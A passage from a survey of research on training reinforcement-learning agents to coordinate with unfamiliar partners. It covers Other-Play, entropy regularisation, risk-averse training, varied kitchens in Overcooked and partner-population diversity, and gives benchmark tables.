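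Two ablations (versions of the experiment with one element removed) ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents received a description of each fixed strategy, or a marker for another learning agent, before the game began, so they no longer needed to work out whom they faced. In the other, the agents trained only with another learning agent, so they had no varied co-players to identify. Both results fit the proposed explanation. The second is slightly harder to interpret for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also changed its network's initial training from games between fixed strategies to games of random moves.

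The stages were less clear with A2C. Its extorter earned about 1.25 against the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for PPI's, and its irregular play suggested that it had found a quirk of that particular agent. When two A2C extorters trained together, they first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues also prove that PPI has an equilibrium, in which each agent predicts as well as it can the games that result from all the agents' predictions. The proof requires letting agents randomise over networks or settling for a local optimum, and it does not imply that the equilibrium is cooperative.

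The clearest result for partner generalisation comes from the first stage, where training with varied partners was enough to make an agent work out who its partner was during play. The cooperation came from agents whose weights changed while they trained together, so it isn't evidence that two strangers would cooperate when they first meet. The second stage also shows that a partner who knows how an agent adapts can take advantage of that agent.

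### Slow learning and irreversible mistakes

An agent that adapts to its partner during play can lose rounds while it learns what the partner does. Suppose a partner picks one of ten levers at random and pulls it every round, and the agent has to pull the same one. If the agent sees the partner's choice after each round, it misses 0.9 rounds on average before it can match every time. If it sees only its own reward, it has to try the levers in turn and misses 4.5 on average. These losses matter little in a long game, but adaptation is useless in a one-round game because there is no later round in which to use what the agent learns.

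Some mistakes can't be repaired. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example with these payoffs to the agent:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays 1 until the agent first plays 2, and then plays 3 forever. The other plays 2 until the agent first plays 1, and then also plays 3 forever. An agent that knows its partner can earn 2 in every round, but one that guesses wrongly can't earn more than 1 in any later round, even though it learns at once who its partner is. If the two partners are equally likely, the best possible long-run average is 1.5. Loftin and Oliehoek accept that such unforgiving partners may seem unrealistic, but point out that a partner could reasonably fall back on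 a safe option after a bad start.

A learner can also fail with more forgiving partners. Suppose the partner uses fictitious play, a classic learning rule that responds to how often the agent has chosen each action so far. If the agent plays 1 for 100 rounds and then switches to 2, the partner keeps playing 1 for about another 100 rounds. The agent earns nothing during that time, although it would eventually earn 2 per round if it kept playing 2. The longer the agent has played before it changes its action, the longer it must keep to the new one to find out how much it can earn.

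Loftin and Oliehoek turn this into an impossibility theorem. They consider partners with whom any fixed action, if the agent sticks to it for ever, yields the same long-run average whatever happened before. The game has N actions and pays 1 for a match. For every learning algorithm, there is such a partner with whom the algorithm's average falls short of the best fixed action by at least

½ · [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

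where δ can be as small as one likes. The shortfall is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten. The theorem concerns the worst partner for each algorithm, so it doesn't show that ordinary partners are this difficult. It does rule out a guarantee for all of them, and Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt rationally towards the shared goal.

### Misreading an unfamiliar kind of partner

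An agent learns what to look for from its training partners, which may mislead it when a stranger behaves differently from them. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tests this in OvercookedV2. The agents were sequence models, the type of network behind language models, and learned from about 150 million recorded steps of play with 80 partners, all trained with reinforcement learning. The test partners were hand-written programs from four families, ranging from cooks who did little unaided to cooks who could run the kitchen alone.

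In familiar kitchens, three ways of training the sequence models gave average scores of 8.1, 7.4 and 8.3, while random play scored 7.4. Scores did not rise as the agents gained experience with a partner. In one kitchen, with the least helpful partners, two of the methods scored −18.0 and −23.4, while random play scored 0.0. Showing the lower-scoring agent its partner's actions raised its score only to −14.5. Larger networks helped modestly, and longer histories helped in only a few settings.

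This is strong evidence that these methods do not adapt reliably, but weaker evidence about the cause. The failures persisted in further benchmark tests with held-out partners of the trained kind, so an unfamiliar kind of partner can't be the whole explanation. Feedback was also scarce: many scores with the two less helpful families were exactly zero, and an agent that never earns a reward can't use rewards to tell a good response from a bad one. In the games that Charakorn and colleagues used, the agent received feedback at every step on whether it had chosen well.

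People are particularly hard to model because the same behaviour can have several explanations. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, imagine a person who leaves a household robot to carry a bulky object. The person may prefer that division of work or may be unable to lift the object, and the robot should plan differently in each case. They argue that the agent needs an explicit model of its current partner that it can reuse in other tasks, and that a policy that merely copes with many partners isn't enough.

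Tisnikar and colleagues' method describes a partner by a list of things it can or can't do. After each task, the agent simulates how the task would have gone under different lists and favours the lists whose simulations best match what happened. The basic version assumes that the partner follows the best available plan. In 225 recordings of 15 people playing Overcooked, people often departed from that plan, which made the estimates of their abilities unreliable. Considering a range of plausible plans for each list improved the estimates substantially. The method needs no partner population, but the designer must supply a model of the task and decide in advance which abilities to consider.

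## The case for doing without a population of partners

Building a population of partners takes effort and guesswork, so some researchers train a single self-play agent instead. They either change the training rule so that the agent can't count on its copy to behave exactly as it does, or keep the rule and vary the task.

### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method of Hu and colleagues, targets conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping the names of A and B is a symmetry of the meeting-point game. In Hanabi, the five colours can trade places in 120 ways. The agent trains with a copy of itself whose policy has gone through a random relabelling φ:

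maximise over π: E_φ [ J(π, φ(π)) ]

In the lever game, two players get a reward of 1 if they both pull the same one of nine levers, or 0.9 if they both pull a tenth. In self-play, an agent that always pulls the third lever scores 1. Other-Play pairs it with a relabelled copy of itself that is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the same policy scores 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. No other lever has the same reward as the tenth, so relabelling leaves it unchanged and an agent that pulls it still scores 0.9. The tenth lever is therefore the best choice under Other-Play, though not in self-play.

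Each player sees its own shuffled version of the game in every training episode. One player's red card may be the other's blue card, so the pair can't agree that a red hint means "discard your first card". Hu and colleagues compare this with domain randomisation, where a designer trains an object detector on random camera angles so that the angle stops mattering. The aim is similar to IRM's, but the designer has to specify in advance what shouldn't matter, whereas IRM is meant to infer it from differences between data sources.

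In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents that also learned to predict which cards were playable, it raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores barely changed. Some private conventions survived because they work the same way for every colour. One agent, for example, used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card.

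Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and ran out of lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 and ran out of lives in 85% of games. The sample is small, but the low scores with the self-play agent are more interesting because it had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

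The main practical drawback of Other-Play is that the designer has to know the game's symmetries. Treutlein and colleagues also show that several incompatible policies can be optimal under its objective, with nothing to make separate training runs choose the same one. Suppose two players choose among three meeting points. They get a reward of 1 if they meet at A or at B, 0.2 if one is at A and the other at C, and 0 otherwise. The 0.2 reward means that swapping A and B is no longer a symmetry, so Other-Play has nothing to relabel and separate runs can again settle on different points. Treutlein and colleagues prove that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but they object that zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

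Gessler and colleagues found that Other-Play could improve cross-play in the signalling kitchens of OvercookedV2. But Other-Play and the other methods they tried did poorly in many of these kitchens, especially where the cooks had to work out a protocol during play.

### More randomness in training

A designer may not need to know the symmetries. Many training algorithms already give the agent a small bonus for the entropy of its policy, to keep it exploring. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, argue that a much larger bonus can stop separate training runs from settling on different conventions. They illustrate this with a one-round game in which both players receive the payoff shown:

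| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play pairs settle on action 1 or action 2 and score 2. When agents from separate runs meet, they score 2 or −2, averaging 0. Action 3 would have earned them 1 every time. It is also the best response to a partner who chooses at random, since actions 1 and 2 each average only 0.33 with that partner. A large entropy bonus keeps both copies close to random for long enough that neither drifts towards a private convention. In this game, the bonus's weight, α, must exceed a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2. After training, the designer removes the randomness by having the agent always take its most probable action.

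Forkel and colleagues prove that every fully cooperative game with finitely many states, actions and steps has such a threshold. Above it, training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that policy treats symmetric options alike, so cross-play scores equal self-play scores. The theorem assumes exact, infinitesimally small training steps and a separate set of parameters for every possible history, which is impossible in a large game. In an earlier version, Forkel and colleagues also covered ordinary noisy steps, but they withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof.

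The effect in Hanabi was still very large. The table compares α = 0.01 with a higher value, which was 0.08 for five players and 0.05 for other player counts. Each row is based on only four or five training runs per setting.

| Players | Self-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Self-play, higher α | Cross-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
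| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, this plain method beat the best earlier cross-play score of 24.30, set by an algorithm designed for cross-play. In some Overcooked kitchens, cross-play kept improving up to α = 0.50, while the earlier Overcooked studies that Forkel and colleagues cite used at most 0.1. Some of the reported advantage of other methods over self-play may therefore come from a poor choice of α for the self-play agents.

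Randomness during training can stop agents from learning strategies that need a reliable partner. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off with no penalty, lose points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then guesses the animal, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or ends the game for 1 point. A private code using the light scores 10 in self-play, but −10 if two players learned opposite codes. If the penalty for showing the animal is 3 points, showing it scores 7 with any sensible partner, and strong entropy regularisation finds this solution. If the penalty is 8, showing it still scores 2, which is better than ending the game. But Bob is so random during training that he often guesses wrongly even when he can see the animal, so Alice learns to end the game instead. Forkel and colleagues met a similar problem in Yokai,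 where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only once α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

E3T, introduced by Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023) in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, adds randomness only to the partner. The agent trains with a partner that mixes the agent's own current policy with a random policy, so it doesn't need a population trained beforehand. The agent also learns to predict what its partner will do. A noisy partner takes the agent into more unfamiliar states than an exact copy would. In Overcooked, most of the cross-play gap comes from such states, so exposure to them could alone explain much of the benefit of E3T and of higher entropy.

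### Preparing for a less helpful partner

Qu and colleagues point out that entropy regularisation doesn't stop an agent from leaving the work to its partner. They study games in which the players share a reward but each pays for its own effort. Let U(x, y) be the agent's expected payoff, net of its effort, when it plays strategy x and its partner plays y. A strategically risk-averse agent instead maximises

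min over p: [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p, y) ]

Here p is an imagined strategy that replaces the partner's real one, and KL(p, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The imagined partner lowers the agent's payoff as much as it can, but the divergence penalty limits how far it departs from the real partner. When τ is close to zero, the penalty is large enough to prevent almost any departure, so the agent maximises its ordinary expected payoff. When τ is very large, the agent prepares for nearly the worst partner possible.

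In one of their examples, both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces the worker's own payoff by 0.4. An agent that works is therefore sure of 0.6. If its partner works 90% of the time, an agent that shirks averages 0.9, so an ordinary learner shirks. With τ = 1, the risk-adjusted value of shirking is 0.84, still more than the 0.6 from working. With τ = 5, the imagined partner works only about 6% of the time and the value of shirking falls to 0.45, so the agent does better to work.

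Qu and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions. They measure free-riding by the difference between the two players' expected effort costs. If risk aversion τ exceeds C/δ², this difference is at most δ in every equilibrium. C depends on the game and on how much randomness the players' strategies include. Halving δ may therefore require four times as much risk aversion. Intuitively, a free-rider has the most to lose if its partner stops working.

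Guarding against a bad partner can increase the reward with a good one, though it usually reduces it. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalised for the force it applies. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed, so the object stops short. Moderate risk aversion raises this to 40% each, which is the best result they can get with equal effort. If both push harder than that, the added penalty outweighs the benefit of moving the object closer.

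Finding the worst p exactly would take too much computation, so the practical algorithm, SRPO, trains an adversary alongside each agent. The adversary takes the partner's place and is trained to lower the agent's return, subject to the same divergence penalty. Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with IPPO, the ordinary independent training in which each agent runs its own copy of PPO.

In a simplified Overcooked game with a penalty for every move, one agent in each IPPO pair always learned to stand still while the other did the work. When two of these idle agents from different pairs played together, they got nothing done. SRPO agents shared the work, and their scores hardly fell with new partners. In a game where two chasers must catch a runner, SRPO did slightly worse in training but much better with unfamiliar teammates and with an unfamiliar runner. SRPO was also more stable in cross-play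 in a small four-player version of Hanabi, but that comparison used an entropy weight of only 0.001 for both methods, a fiftieth of what Forkel and colleagues used for four players in the full game. It is therefore weak evidence of how SRPO compares with well-tuned entropy regularisation in Hanabi, where players have no effort to save.

They also trained small language models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) to solve school mathematics problems in pairs. Each model answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading its partner's. In all six pairings of different-sized models meeting for the first time, SRPO raised the share of problems that both models got right. The gains ranged from 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points, with the largest being from 71.1% to 84.8%. When paired with a weaker model without this training, the SRPO models' own answers were 1.6 to 8.4 points more accurate than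 those of the IPPO models. This is encouraging evidence that the method can work outside grid games, but none of the main comparisons included agents trained with a partner population.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the cook

Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), the method of Jha and colleagues, keeps ordinary self-play and changes the task in every episode. The "environments" in its name are tasks, such as kitchen layouts, rather than sources of data in the IRM sense. If J(π, π; m) is the self-play return on task m, CEC maximises its average over randomly generated tasks:

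maximise over π: E_m [ J(π, π; m) ]

Jha and colleagues first tried this in the Dual Destination game, in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must move to different green squares. Every step costs each agent 1 point, and each step with both squares occupied earns 3. Ordinary self-play agents settle on who goes up and who goes down, and fail with a partner that learned the opposite. The CEC agents trained with the agents and squares placed at random, but never in the positions used in the test. With partners from other training runs they scored 0.931, where 1 means earning the full reward at every step. An agent that responded perfectly from the start would score 0.955, because it needs three steps to reach its square.

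The advantage was smaller in harder versions. When agents could see only the squares next to them, CEC scored 0.74 and Fictitious Co-Play 0.61. When Jha and colleagues added a second pair of squares, which made four ways to succeed, CEC scored 0.404 on the original positions and Fictitious Co-Play 0.251. With more ways to succeed, agents also had more ways to clash, and varying the positions did not fully solve that problem.

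For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 different kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts, places the equipment and the cooks at random, and sometimes rotates the whole kitchen by 90 degrees. They excluded the standard arrangements from training, but the agents had practised within the same walls, so these arrangements test performance in unfamiliar kitchens less strictly than their exclusion suggests.

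CEC agents averaged higher cross-play scores in the five standard kitchens than agents trained specifically for each one, including Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents. On 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero. Each of those agents had seen only one kitchen, so this result shows how narrow their skill was but isn't evidence of how well they handle new partners. Extra practice in a single kitchen raised the CEC agents' cross-play score there but lowered their scores in new kitchens.

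Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. People scored significantly more with CEC than with Fictitious Co-Play, but less than with E3T, which, unlike CEC, had trained in the kitchens used for the test. But they rated CEC best at adapting to them and most enjoyable to play with, and they collided with it least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents get out of the way even when this lowers the score, and that they adapt to people who are following a poor plan. A designer who cares mainly about soups delivered in a known kitchen would still choose E3T on this evidence.

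### Varying both

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed that CEC agents still form conventions. In their foraging game, which resembles the meeting-point game, two agents on a grid must meet at one of two goals and stay there. CEC agents coped well with new goal positions when they played with familiar partners. When both the partners and the positions were new, they earned only about half as much as agents trained by the new method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP).

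CECP brings the population back. Zhang and colleagues first train several CEC agents separately, then freeze each at an early, middle and late stage of training. A new agent practises with these partners in randomly generated tasks:

maximise over π: E_m E_k [ J(π, π_k; m) ]

The frozen partners had learned different habits. In Coordination Ring, for example, some cooks holding an onion in the bottom left corner went clockwise and others went anticlockwise. As a group, though, they were no more varied than the usual populations. On a measure of how much partners' actions differ in the same state, they averaged 0.30 across the five standard kitchens, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Again, a high diversity score did not distinguish the best agent.

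Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's noisy partners to CEC. The result averaged 28 in the standard kitchens, against 131 for CEC alone. They thought that the noise, on top of constantly changing kitchens, called for larger networks and longer training. CECP instead gives the agent a second job, which is to predict the next state of the game. An encoder summarises the episode so far as a code z_t, and training minimises

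−log p(s_{t+1} | z_t, a_t)

where a_t is the agent's own action. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, a correct prediction requires knowing both what the partner will do and what the pot will then contain. The code therefore has to carry information about the partner as well as the kitchen. When Zhang and colleagues removed this task, cross-play scores fell clearly.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell from the code whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and that its accuracy improved as the episode went on. The classifier couldn't do this from a CEC agent's internal state. In one Coordination Ring situation, the top pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the CECP agent tended to fill the nearer pot, apparently relying on the partner to bring the last onion. With a beginner,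 it was more likely to go to the top pot and finish a soup by itself. The researchers acknowledge that the code captures a partner's general skill better than its specific intentions.

In their human study, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. They scored significantly more with CECP than with any other agent, including CEC, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population training and CoMeDi. They also rated CECP as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. The study left out E3T, the method that outscored CEC with people, so these results don't show whether CECP would beat it.

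CECP's lead over CEC is also hard to attribute to varied partners alone, because CECP adds the prediction task too and needs much more training. Every partner goes through a full CEC run before the final agent starts training.

### Why should new kitchens help with new cooks?

The simplest explanation for CEC's results is that training covers more states. Gessler and colleagues greatly improved cross-play in some kitchens just by varying the starting states, and CEC also varies where everything starts. Jha and colleagues didn't compare CEC with self-play from varied starts in a single kitchen, so we can't tell from their results how much the new layouts add.

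The proposed explanation is that CEC agents learn the structure of the task instead of a fixed routine. An agent trained in one kitchen can succeed with a rule such as "go to the third cell from the left and interact". In Counter Circuit, one self-play agent always went clockwise and another always went anticlockwise, and they did badly together. A CEC agent spread its time more evenly around the kitchen, stayed close to the equipment that mattered, and could work with both. In the Dual Destination game, CEC agents without a memory never earned a positive reward, which suggests that CEC agents use memory to adjust to the partner or the task during play.

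In IRM's terms, each kitchen can be read as an environment and the fixed routine as a spurious feature, though this is an interpretation that no experiment has tested. The comparison is also loose, because CEC is pooled training with no invariance penalty. It removes the rule about the third cell because the rule fails in most kitchens and so lowers the average return. An invariance penalty is needed only for cues that work well in every training environment but to different degrees, such as colour in Colored MNIST.

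A more serious difficulty is that some habits work equally well in every kitchen. Suppose one agent learns always to go to the goal nearest the top of the grid, and another to the goal nearest the bottom. Each rule succeeds in self-play wherever the goals are, so varying the task doesn't push either agent to change. Even a perfect invariance penalty would leave both rules in place if it treated tasks as the environments. The rules differ only between partners, so an agent has to train with other partners, or altered copies of itself, to learn that its rule is arbitrary. This would explain why CEC agents still clashed in the foraging game.

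Other-Play could alter the copy without training a population. In CEC, both copies see the same kitchen, so "top" means the same thing to both. If the generator produced every kitchen and its mirror image equally often, mirroring would be a symmetry of training as a whole, and Other-Play could reverse top and bottom for one copy only. An agent that always went to the top would then sometimes meet a copy that went to the bottom, so it would have to watch where its partner was heading.

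Stronger entropy regularisation might have a similar effect. Jha et al. and Zhang et al. both trained with an entropy weight of 0.005, a hundredth of the highest value that Forkel et al. found useful in Overcooked. A much larger entropy bonus might therefore remove many of CEC's remaining conventions without a partner population.

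## How much does a wider range of partners help?

If variety helps by covering more kinds of partner, each new kind in training should help the agent with some strangers, and the gains should stop once training includes every kind the agent will meet. If agents instead learn rules that hold with everyone, a few well-chosen partners might be enough. In experiments that vary the number of partners, going from one to a few often helps a great deal, adding more helps much less, and in some games variety makes no difference.

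### Populations of one to sixteen

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test, using four games, in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Overcooked has two cooks, and Capture the Flag has two teams of two. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that regrow only if the players leave some in each patch, so picking greedily benefits the individual but hurts the group. In Traffic Navigation, eight players cross a grid to reach their goals and lose a point whenever they collide.

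Each population had one, two, four or eight agents, and in Capture the Flag some had 16. The agents in a population learned together on a single version of the game, so a population of one amounts to self-play. Every agent got the same number of training steps, so a population of eight took eight times as much training as a population of one. McKee and colleagues then mixed agents from different populations, putting one cook with one stranger, one apple picker with five strangers and one traveller with seven. In Capture the Flag, two teammates from one population played against two opponents from another.

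| Agents in population | Overcooked, reward | Capture the Flag, rating | HarvestPatch, reward | Traffic Navigation, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199.5 | 751 | 191.6 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 263.6 | 936 | 190.5 | 55.7 |
| 4 | 281.1 | 1042 | 186.7 | 57.5 |
| 8 | 302.9 | 1123 | 184.2 | 58.8 |
| 16 | – | 1145 | – | – |

The Capture the Flag ratings use the Elo system. The 394-point lead of 16 agents over one gives an expected score of about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. The lead of 16 agents over eight gives only about 53%. In Overcooked, populations of four and eight did significantly better than self-play, but the difference between two and eight could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Population size had no significant effect in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation.

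The Capture the Flag result is weak evidence about cooperation with strangers, because each agent's teammate came from its own population and only the opponents were unfamiliar. Overcooked is therefore the only one of the four games where a larger population clearly helped agents cooperate with strangers. The experiment may understate the value of variety, since agents that learn together can develop shared habits. In the human study by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered fewer soups with agents from a population that had trained together than with an agent trained on frozen partners.

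### How different were the partners?

One possible explanation for the HarvestPatch result is that the agents in each population were too alike. McKee and colleagues could check this with a measure they call expected action variation. They collect a pool of game states, estimate how often each agent takes each action in each state, and compare the agents two at a time:

variation = average over pairs (i, j) and states s of ½ Σ_a |π_i(a|s) − π_j(a|s)|

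The result is 0 if all agents behave identically and 1 if no two ever take the same action in the same state. If one agent goes left 90% of the time and another 60%, they differ by 0.3. Unlike the entropy measure in Maximum Entropy Population training, this measure distinguishes agents with different habits from agents that all play randomly. A group of two agents that always go left and two that always go right scores 0.67, while a group of four that each toss a coin scores 0.

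With eight agents, the variation was 0.54 in Overcooked, 0.49 in HarvestPatch, 0.44 in Capture the Flag and 0.18 in Traffic Navigation. Too little variety might explain the result in Traffic Navigation, but not in HarvestPatch, where the agents differed more than in Capture the Flag. McKee and colleagues point out that different actions can lead to the same outcome, so the measure may count differences that don't matter. The best way to pick apples may also depend little on who the other pickers are, in which case a self-play agent would gain little from meeting more of them.

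### Varying the task

In a separate experiment, McKee and colleagues used self-play and varied the task instead of the partners. They trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 computer-generated versions of each game and tested them on 100 new versions.

| Training kitchens | Overcooked reward, training kitchens | Overcooked reward, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 359.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 345.5 | 2.8 |
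| 100 | 351.8 | 103.0 |
| 1,000 | 296.6 | 244.6 |
| 10,000 | 284.4 | 274.0 |

The benefit in new kitchens was far larger than any in the population experiment, but it required hundreds of kitchens, and performance in familiar kitchens was somewhat worse. Performance also improved on new versions of the other three games.

Training on varied tasks also helped agents play with unfamiliar players, up to a point. Agents from different training runs were matched on a version of Capture the Flag that all of them had practised. Their ratings rose from 604 for those trained on one version to 1245 for those trained on 100, then fell to 1124 for those trained on 10,000. In Overcooked, scores in a familiar kitchen were also highest for agents trained on 100 or 1,000 kitchens. These results support the idea behind Cross-Environment Cooperation, that practice in many kitchens can help an agent work with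 new partners. They also suggest that when the designer already knows which kitchen the agent will work in, training on too many kitchens can lower its score.

HarvestPatch shows why an agent's own reward can be a misleading measure of cooperation. The highest rewards went to agents that had trained on one version and then joined a group trained on 10,000 versions. Perhaps the group left apples to regrow and the newcomer ate them.

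Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of variety from that of quantity. They trained agents only on recorded games. Adding more tasks improved performance on unseen tasks by an average factor of 3.2 across four games, though the gains eventually levelled off. In a simulated warehouse, adding more recordings of the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but did little for unseen ones. One policy controlled the whole team, so these agents never worked with strangers. The same distinction still applies to partners, because a designer can add either more individuals of a familiar kind or new kinds.

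### More partners or more varied partners?

Charakorn and colleagues varied the number of training partners in their lever and signalling games, where each partner follows a fixed order of levers or a fixed code. They trained with 15, 30, 45 or 60 of the 120 possible partners, keeping the total amount of training the same. In both games, scores with held-out partners rose with the number of training partners.

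They then went back to 60 partners but chose similar ones. In the lever game, they grouped partners whose orders followed the same cycle from different starting points or had the same levers in the same places. In the signalling game, they wrote each code as a list of the numbers 0 to 4, sorted the 120 lists and trained on the first half. In ordinary numerical order, none of the training lists begins with 3 or 4, while 48 of the 60 held-out lists do. In both games, the agents scored as well in training as before but significantly worse with held-out partners, so 60 partners were not enough when they all came from one part of the range.

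This result counts against the idea that varied partners teach general rules. In each game, an agent can succeed with all 120 partners by trying an option, remembering whether it worked, and using it again if it did. This strategy doesn't depend on which numbers a partner's list begins with, so an agent that had fully learned it should have coped with the held-out half, and the agents evidently learned something narrower.

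An invariance penalty might not have helped either. Never trying 3 or 4 in the first place works well with every training partner in the sorted half, so comparing those partners does not reveal that this policy will fail.

### Partners written by a language model

PopGen, the method of Teiletche and colleagues, starts from the same complaint as CoMeDi, that common measures of diversity count differences in movement as differences in strategy. An agent can respond in the same way to every cook who only carries onions, whatever the route, by plating and serving the soup. A cook who only serves requires a different response, because someone else has to load the pot. PopGen therefore looks for variety in written descriptions of what a partner does, such as "onion-to-pot master", and builds the partners as follows:

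1. A language model reads a description of the game and proposes more behaviours than the designer needs. It also gives a probability for each proposal, which encourages it to include unusual ones. It then selects the best.
2. The model writes a short program for each behaviour, and the program plays several trial games.
3. A model that can interpret images judges whether each game matches the description. Another model turns these judgements into advice, and the first model rewrites the program, making up to five attempts in all.

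Writing a program took about eight seconds on average. Teiletche and colleagues also tested an alternative in which the language model writes a reward function and a neural network learns from it, which took about 48 minutes per partner. From new starting positions, the programs matched their descriptions in 66% of games, compared with 43% for the trained networks. The programs also produced better trainees in all four games tested. However, they failed to match their descriptions in about a third of games, so the descriptions overstate how well PopGen controls its partners' behaviour.

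PopGen measures variety by converting each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between the lists. Teiletche and colleagues then trained Overcooked agents with populations of eight partners that had one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct behaviours. Populations with fewer than eight behaviours included copies. The researchers generated five separate populations for each number of behaviours and gave all agents the same training budget.

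Every agent trained with only one or two partner behaviours scored close to zero with at least one of four held-out partners. Worst-case return jumped with three behaviours, and reached an average of up to 39 in larger populations. Adding a fourth behaviour raised the average return by 34%, and then the average levelled off. The diversity of the descriptions also stopped growing at about four behaviours, so the experiment can't show whether greater variety would have brought further gains.

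Their comparison with other methods shows which kinds of partner each population missed. All the populations in this table used four training runs or four PopGen behaviours, and Fictitious Co-Play also used earlier checkpoints.

| Held-out partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Maximum Entropy | Fictitious Co-Play | Self-play population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 | 17 | 12 | 12 |
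| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 113 | 150 | 242 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for soup, then serves | 53 | 112 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Agents from the last two columns earned nothing with partners who only serve, because they never loaded an onion. Their training partners had mostly fetched onions themselves, so the agents had no reason to learn to do it. The earlier checkpoints in Fictitious Co-Play varied the partners' skill but not their preferred job. PopGen had the highest average, but its lead over CoMeDi comes from a single partner. With the other three, CoMeDi averaged 88 and PopGen 47.

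The baselines were weak. Fictitious Co-Play had four training runs here, compared with 32 in the original study. When Teiletche and colleagues paired each of 20 self-play partners with itself, serving soup made up 0% of its recorded actions, rounded to the nearest percentage point. The original Fictitious Co-Play partners included finished agents that could deliver soup. The comparison is poor evidence that PopGen beats a well-trained population, but it clearly shows what happens when a population's partners leave out a job.

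Teiletche and colleagues also report that self-play runs "collapse" to a few conventions in a game where two players must meet at one of four landmarks. Four runs covered 2.8 landmarks on average, close to the 2.7 expected by chance if each run independently settled on one of four equally likely landmarks. Extra runs should fix the problem in that game. They would help much less in the kitchen, where all 20 runs favoured onions and none learned to specialise in serving.

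### Variety and quality

A language model could make its descriptions very diverse by writing nonsense, so PopGen's developers had another model grade each behaviour from 0 to 5 on realism, relevance to the game and specificity. Asking for one behaviour at a time, without showing the earlier ones, gave the highest quality, 14.45 out of 15, but a diversity of only 0.446. PopGen scored 12.74 for quality and 0.728 for diversity. Asking for batches with probabilities but without the final selection gave almost the same diversity, 0.726, but a lower quality, 12.03.

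These scores show that selection improves the descriptions, but they don't show that training with higher-rated descriptions produces better agents. Even untrained partners were useful in Fictitious Co-Play, so an unrealistic partner may help if it leaves the kitchen in a state that real partners also produce. At best, it wastes training time if the agent has to learn a response that no real partner will require.

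### What each test counts as a stranger

| Experiment | Training partners | Strangers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| McKee and colleagues | Agents learning in the same population | Agents from other runs of the same algorithm |
| Charakorn and colleagues | Fixed lever orders or codes | Other orders or codes of the same form |
| Teiletche and colleagues | Programs written by a language model | Programs specified in advance without a language model |

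Charakorn and colleagues also tested agents with partners that had learned their behaviour, but those agents had all trained with the standard 60 partners, so the test doesn't show how the number of training partners affects play with another algorithm. None of the three experiments varied the range of training partners and then tested the agents with people.

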